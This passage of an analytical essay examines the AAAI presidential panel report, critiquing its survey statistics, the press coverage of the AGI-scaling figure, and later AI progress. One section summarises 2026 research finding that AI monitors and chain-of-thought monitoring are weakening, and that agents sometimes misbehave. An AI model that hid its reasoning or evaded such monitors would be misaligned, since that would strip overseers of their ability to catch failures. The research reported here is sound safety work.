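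Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and Conitzer and Russell do not say how many chose this one. Nearly all the percentages fit a group of 160 people, about a third of the 475. The 55.63% who wanted more coordination, for instance, would be 89 of 160. People tend to pick subjects they work on, so the figure for relevance is not surprising and cannot support the chapter's claim of "broad recognition" among AI researchers. The chapter also sums up the answers as a "growing consensus," but a single survey cannot show that a consensus is growing.

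The respondents also seem to have had different priorities from the chapter's chairs. The respondents' three leading concerns are all problems that already exist. The chapter gives no figure for loss of control, so it is unclear whether respondents rejected it as a pressing challenge or were never given it as an option. In written comments, some respondents wanted legal accountability and enforced safety standards, while others found AI ethics too vague and too political to be useful.

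Respondents agreed more strongly about testing. In the chapter on evaluation, chaired by Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International, 75% agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was impeding research progress, and only 8% disagreed. AI systems are usually tested on benchmarks, but a model can score well by recalling the answers if the questions were in its training data. Benchmarks also reveal little about what happens when ordinary people use a system at work. Asked to name the biggest obstacle, 40% of respondents chose the lack of suitable methods.

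The evaluation chapter also makes a weaker inference, treating the gap between 75% and 58% as a sign of concern that companies are rushing AI into use. The 58% are the respondents who agreed that organizations would be reluctant to deploy AI without better evaluation, which is closer to the opposite.

These doubts about testing matter for ethics and safety because most of the checks that Conitzer and Russell discuss depend on testing. Myers's chapter also uses "alignment" to mean a user's ability to control and adjust a system, whereas Conitzer and Russell call a system aligned if it helps bring about futures that humans prefer. A chatbot that writes whatever a scammer asks for would be well aligned in Myers's sense but badly aligned in Conitzer and Russell's. A policymaker who read both chapters could easily miss the difference.

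### Alignment and monitoring since 2025

Conitzer and Russell cited no experiment for their judgment that alignment methods were brittle, but findings from late 2026 broadly support it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes do not.

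Developers therefore use monitors, often a second AI system that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Researchers at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Either ability makes the written reasoning less useful to a monitor. They found that models which are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some later stages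 of training can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They acknowledged that both measures are imperfect, but they expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

Developers use monitors as a fallback for when alignment fails, so these results do not test brittleness itself. They better support the chapter's broader claim that the technical means are lacking. They also count against a hope in the presidents' letter that AI could help oversee other AI. Developers now do this routinely, but they cannot assume it will keep working as well as it does today.

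### How people have used the report

Press coverage soon turned to AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the headline finding to "a panel of hundreds" of AI researchers, confusing the 25 panelists with the 475 survey respondents.

The Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, mentioned the panel's work in a July 2025 white paper. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks et al., 2025) describes six directions that might come after today's large neural networks, such as combining them with symbolic AI or running AI on quantum computers. It presents the project as a complement to the AAAI's and notes that Rossi described the two in the same way at one of the project's roundtables. The six directions are based on the project's own discussions with AI researchers, including AAAI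 fellows, rather than on the panel's findings.

The AAAI's main effort to keep the report in use has been a series of video discussions moderated by Rossi as past president. The series began in December 2025 with Russell, Eric Horvitz and Holger Hoos discussing AGI. Lucy Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) announced the second discussion in January, on AI perception versus reality. Its speakers included Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models who had not been on the report's panel. AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) covered the fifth, on agents, in June, and Smith announced the sixth, on factuality and trustworthiness, in July.

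A week later, Smith announced a discussion of AI and scientific integrity, which is not one of the report's 17 chapters. The speakers discussed papers that authors had rewritten with a language model and submitted twice, and the tools developed for the AAAI's 2026 conference to catch them. Ellison had told Association Adviser in May that the report was unfinished and that the society planned to add chapters in the coming months. Scientific integrity may be one of them, and the AAAI can act on it alone because it runs the conferences.

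There is no clear sign that a government or funding agency has based a decision on the report. Officials may have read it without citing it, but the ethics and safety chapter would not have helped them much with a budget, because it does not rank its questions by priority or give their costs.

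## What the survey found about artificial general intelligence

In the panel report's most quoted survey result, 76% of the people who answered the questions on AGI thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Scaling up means building larger systems and training them with more data and computing power. News outlets reported the figure in March 2025, and many presented it as AI researchers' verdict on large language models. This overstated the result, because the respondents were volunteers from one society's community and the question covered more than language models.

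### Who answered

Rossi wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community," and 475 people took part in the survey. In her introduction to the AAAI report, she wrote that about 20% of them were students. Of all respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

Rossi did not say who received the questionnaire or how many people did not reply. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprinted Nature feature from November 2025, says the society "asked its members." If the society asked all of its roughly 8,000 members and nobody else, about 6% replied. People with strong opinions are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so a low response rate could distort the results in a way that nobody can measure afterwards.

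Only about 90 of the 475 respondents worked in corporate research, and that includes every kind of company, so the survey mostly left out the knowledge and bias of researchers at the leading labs. Those researchers see results before anyone else, which helps them judge how far current methods can go, but they also have more to gain from optimism than professors do.

### The answers about AGI

Respondents could doubt that scaling would produce AGI for many reasons, such as thinking that AI needs a robot body to learn common sense or that training data will run out. The question also gave no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within three years would give the same answer as someone who thought AGI impossible.

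RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) also reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough for AGI. Neural networks are the systems of weighted connections behind language models and most other modern AI. This result concerns which methods AGI would need rather than how far to scale them up, and a person could hold either view without the other.

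The remaining answers were about what researchers and governments should do. The AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. The choice was slightly artificial, since most companies pursuing AGI would say they do both. Most respondents (82%) wanted AGI to be under public control if a private company developed it, which goes well beyond the AAAI presidents' 2023 request that companies share access to their models.

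Seventy percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until its safety was assured. This did not necessarily mean they opposed the 2023 pause letter, which asked for six months, whereas a halt until researchers know how to control AGI fully might never end. According to RTInsights, some respondents also thought that nobody could enforce a halt, which is different from thinking that a halt would be bad. Rossi raised a similar objection in 2026.

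### Symbolic methods

In the other widely reported result, from the chapter on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic.

The 61.8% figure is hard to interpret. It covers respondents who chose 50% or more, and the other 38.2% chose 25% or less. Nobody chose a value in between, so respondents probably picked from a short list of fixed values, and someone who thought the answer was a third would have had to round up or down. Since 24.8% chose 75% or more, about 37% must have chosen at least 50% but less than 75%, and people also tend to pick 50% when they have no idea.

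The meaning of "half" is also unclear. Scientific American describes Stockfish, the best chess program, as a neural network paired with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. One could measure its symbolic share by lines of code, computing time or how much worse it plays without the tree, and each method would give a different percentage.

On a clearer question in the same chapter, 76.9% of respondents rated combining learning with reasoning as very important, giving it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence that they wanted mixed methods, though it doesn't show how much of each they wanted.

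The chapter's chairs were surprised that only 37.4% of respondents thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and they suggested that researchers should better communicate the success of formal methods. A simpler explanation is that most people would call a doctor's diagnosis reasoning even though it is sometimes wrong.

Rossi agreed with the majority on both points. She told IBM's staff writer Sascha Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that AI had to "truly understand, not just predict" to get anywhere near AGI. She noted that some models could solve Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level but failed at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. She favored systems in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes sense. IBM, her employer, has a research project on such systems, but she had worked on constraint solvers long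 before joining the company and would probably have favored this approach anyway.

### Hype

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the AAAI's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of those who answered his questions, 79% disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality". Brooks concluded that they found the perception overblown. Some may have disagreed because they thought the public underestimated AI, but his reading is probably right for most of them, because 74% also said that hype was driving the direction of research.

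His chapter adds that 90% agreed the mismatch was hindering research. This figure deserves less weight because the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", and anyone who answered it had to accept that there was a mismatch and that it did harm. The chapter also says that 59% were in favor of the community keeping a public record of predictions about AI and checking them regularly, but the two groups that make up this total, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%.

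Brooks gave a good example of the damage hype can do. Social scientists had studied how to help truck drivers who would lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, but the predictions they relied on turned out to be far too optimistic.

### How many people stand behind a percentage

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so every topic had far fewer than 475 answers. The chapters on reasoning, hype and embodied AI give the share of respondents who answered. The percentages on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of 160 people, and most of those on reasoning are consistent with a group of 262. These group sizes are inferred from the percentages, and the numbers of people in the table are approximate.

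| Topic | People who answered | Example of a result | People behind it | Share of all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 262 | 61.8% think at least half the techniques must be symbolic | 162 | 34% |
| Hype | 171 | 79% say perception does not match reality | 135 | 28% |
| Ethics and safety | 160 | 55.63% want the two research communities to coordinate more | 89 | 19% |
| Embodied AI | 147 | 75% think embodiment is important for the future of AI research | 110 | 23% |

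Most respondents (76%) doubted scaling, but it is unclear how many people answered the questions on AGI. That number affects the margin of error, which for a percentage from a random sample is usually 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who responded. If all 475 answered, the margin on 76% is about 3.8 points. If only 160 did, it is about 6.6 points, which would put the true figure between roughly 69% and 83%.

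But the formula works only if the people who answered were a random sample, and here people chose whether to answer. Suppose 160 people answered and 122 of them were doubters. Any number of the other 315 might have been doubters too, so the share among all 475 could be anywhere from 26% to 92%. The extremes are very unlikely, but no formula can rule them out. The same problem arises in generalizing from the 475 to all AI researchers. Brooks and Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, both warned readers about self-selection.

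Self-selection may have influenced the result on symbolic methods in particular. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the subject was relevant to their own research. People who build solvers are more likely than others to answer questions about reasoning and to think that AI needs solvers.

### How the press retold the result

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed the result in two ways. It said that 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and it described the companies as having reached a dead end. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, made the first change too. Fortune (2025) quoted the survey's wording, but to support a remark about language models by Yann LeCun, then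 Meta's chief AI scientist. TechSpot came closer to the survey's result, referring to more computing power and data for current AI models.

Replacing "current AI approaches" with "language models" is the smaller error, because anyone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI also doubts that language models will. But the change suggests that respondents had more faith in the other current approaches, which they did not say.

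"Dead end" is worse, because a method can keep improving for years, and be very useful, without leading to AGI. Live Science also cited OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5 as evidence of stagnation, but OpenAI released it that August.

Stuart Russell gave Live Science a more careful argument. He said current approaches all train large "feedforward circuits," which pass information through a fixed series of steps from input to output. Such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. He pointed out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by exploiting those gaps. The argument is weaker against reasoning models, which were new at the time, because they output intermediate results and take them back as input, so they can run the circuit as many times as a problem requires.

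The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, later used the 76% figure in an argument about existential risk. The figure gives that argument little support, because doubt about one route to AGI is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Another route may be short. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether current progress will continue from the question of whether it is heading toward AGI at all. It also describes a stronger form of doubt, that current systems may be unable even to invent the architectures that could reach AGI. Using the survey to argue that AGI is distant requires this stronger claim, which the 76% did not endorse. In his chapter, Mackworth was fairly hopeful about building human-level machines, writing that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to intelligent embodied agents that match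 or surpass people.

The figure is even weaker evidence about safety. Russell doubts that scaling will lead to AGI, yet he signed the pause letter and has long warned about losing control of AI. A new method could be harder to control than the present one, and a system could do serious damage without matching people at everything.

### Progress since the survey

The respondents answered between summer 2024 and spring 2025, while the panel was at work. More than a year later, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a constraint problem of the kind Rossi used to study. A solver must decide whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three of the statements.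 Many researchers had believed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of statements. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof. A month later, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers.

Rossi had used mathematics as her example of the limits of deep learning, but it became one of the areas where AI advanced most. Her proposed remedy held up better, because a proof checker closely resembles the symbolic component she had described to Brodsky. Lean, the checker used for the refutation, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

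A model with a proof checker could count as a "current approach" or as one of the mixed methods that respondents wanted, depending on what the checker does. In a survey of research from 2020 to 2025, Mättas, Järv and Tammet call a system neurosymbolic only if the symbolic part takes a direct role in learning or inference. By their definition, a model that finds a proof alone and has Lean check it at the end is just using a tool. The model arguably qualifies if it uses Lean's error messages to try again, or if its developers reward it in training for proofs that pass. Others use the word much more loosely. Gary Marcus, a longtime advocate of neurosymbolic AI, told Scientific American that it covers "a very large universe".

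Under the looser definition, mixed systems were already among current methods when people took the survey. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, Scientific American's example, was solving Olympiad problems in 2024. So respondents who wanted mixed systems and those who trusted current methods can both cite the results of 2026 as support.

The refutation is still stronger evidence against the doubters than for them, because a checker that rejects bad proofs cannot come up with good ones. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in which an internal version of Claude, its language model, found the central algorithm without human input. It is hard to see how half of that achievement was symbolic. But mathematics suits this kind of AI unusually well because a computer can check for certain whether an answer is right. No such check exists for running a hospital, and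 proofs do not address Mackworth's point that common sense about the physical world comes from acting in it.

Supporters of mixed methods were still making their case in early 2026. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, published by the AAAI in March, Belle and Marcus (2026) argued against the idea that scaling is all AI needs. A month earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. New results cannot easily settle such a dispute because there is no agreed test for AGI.

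The panel's video discussions are little help in finding out whether its members changed their minds. The AAAI video on AGI appeared in December 2025, but UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025) advertised a live AAAI webinar with the same three speakers and Rossi for 16 June. The video is probably a recording of that webinar, so the views in it would be only three months newer than the report.

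Some forecasters have changed their minds. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, a narrow basis for such a large claim. But if that estimate is right, current systems are helping to develop their successors, and AGI could arrive soon even if the 76% are right about scaling.

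People will be able to judge the accuracy of the group's forecast by 2028 because it has a date. The AAAI's question about scaling had no date and no test for AGI, so it is poorly suited to the public record of predictions that most of Brooks's respondents wanted.
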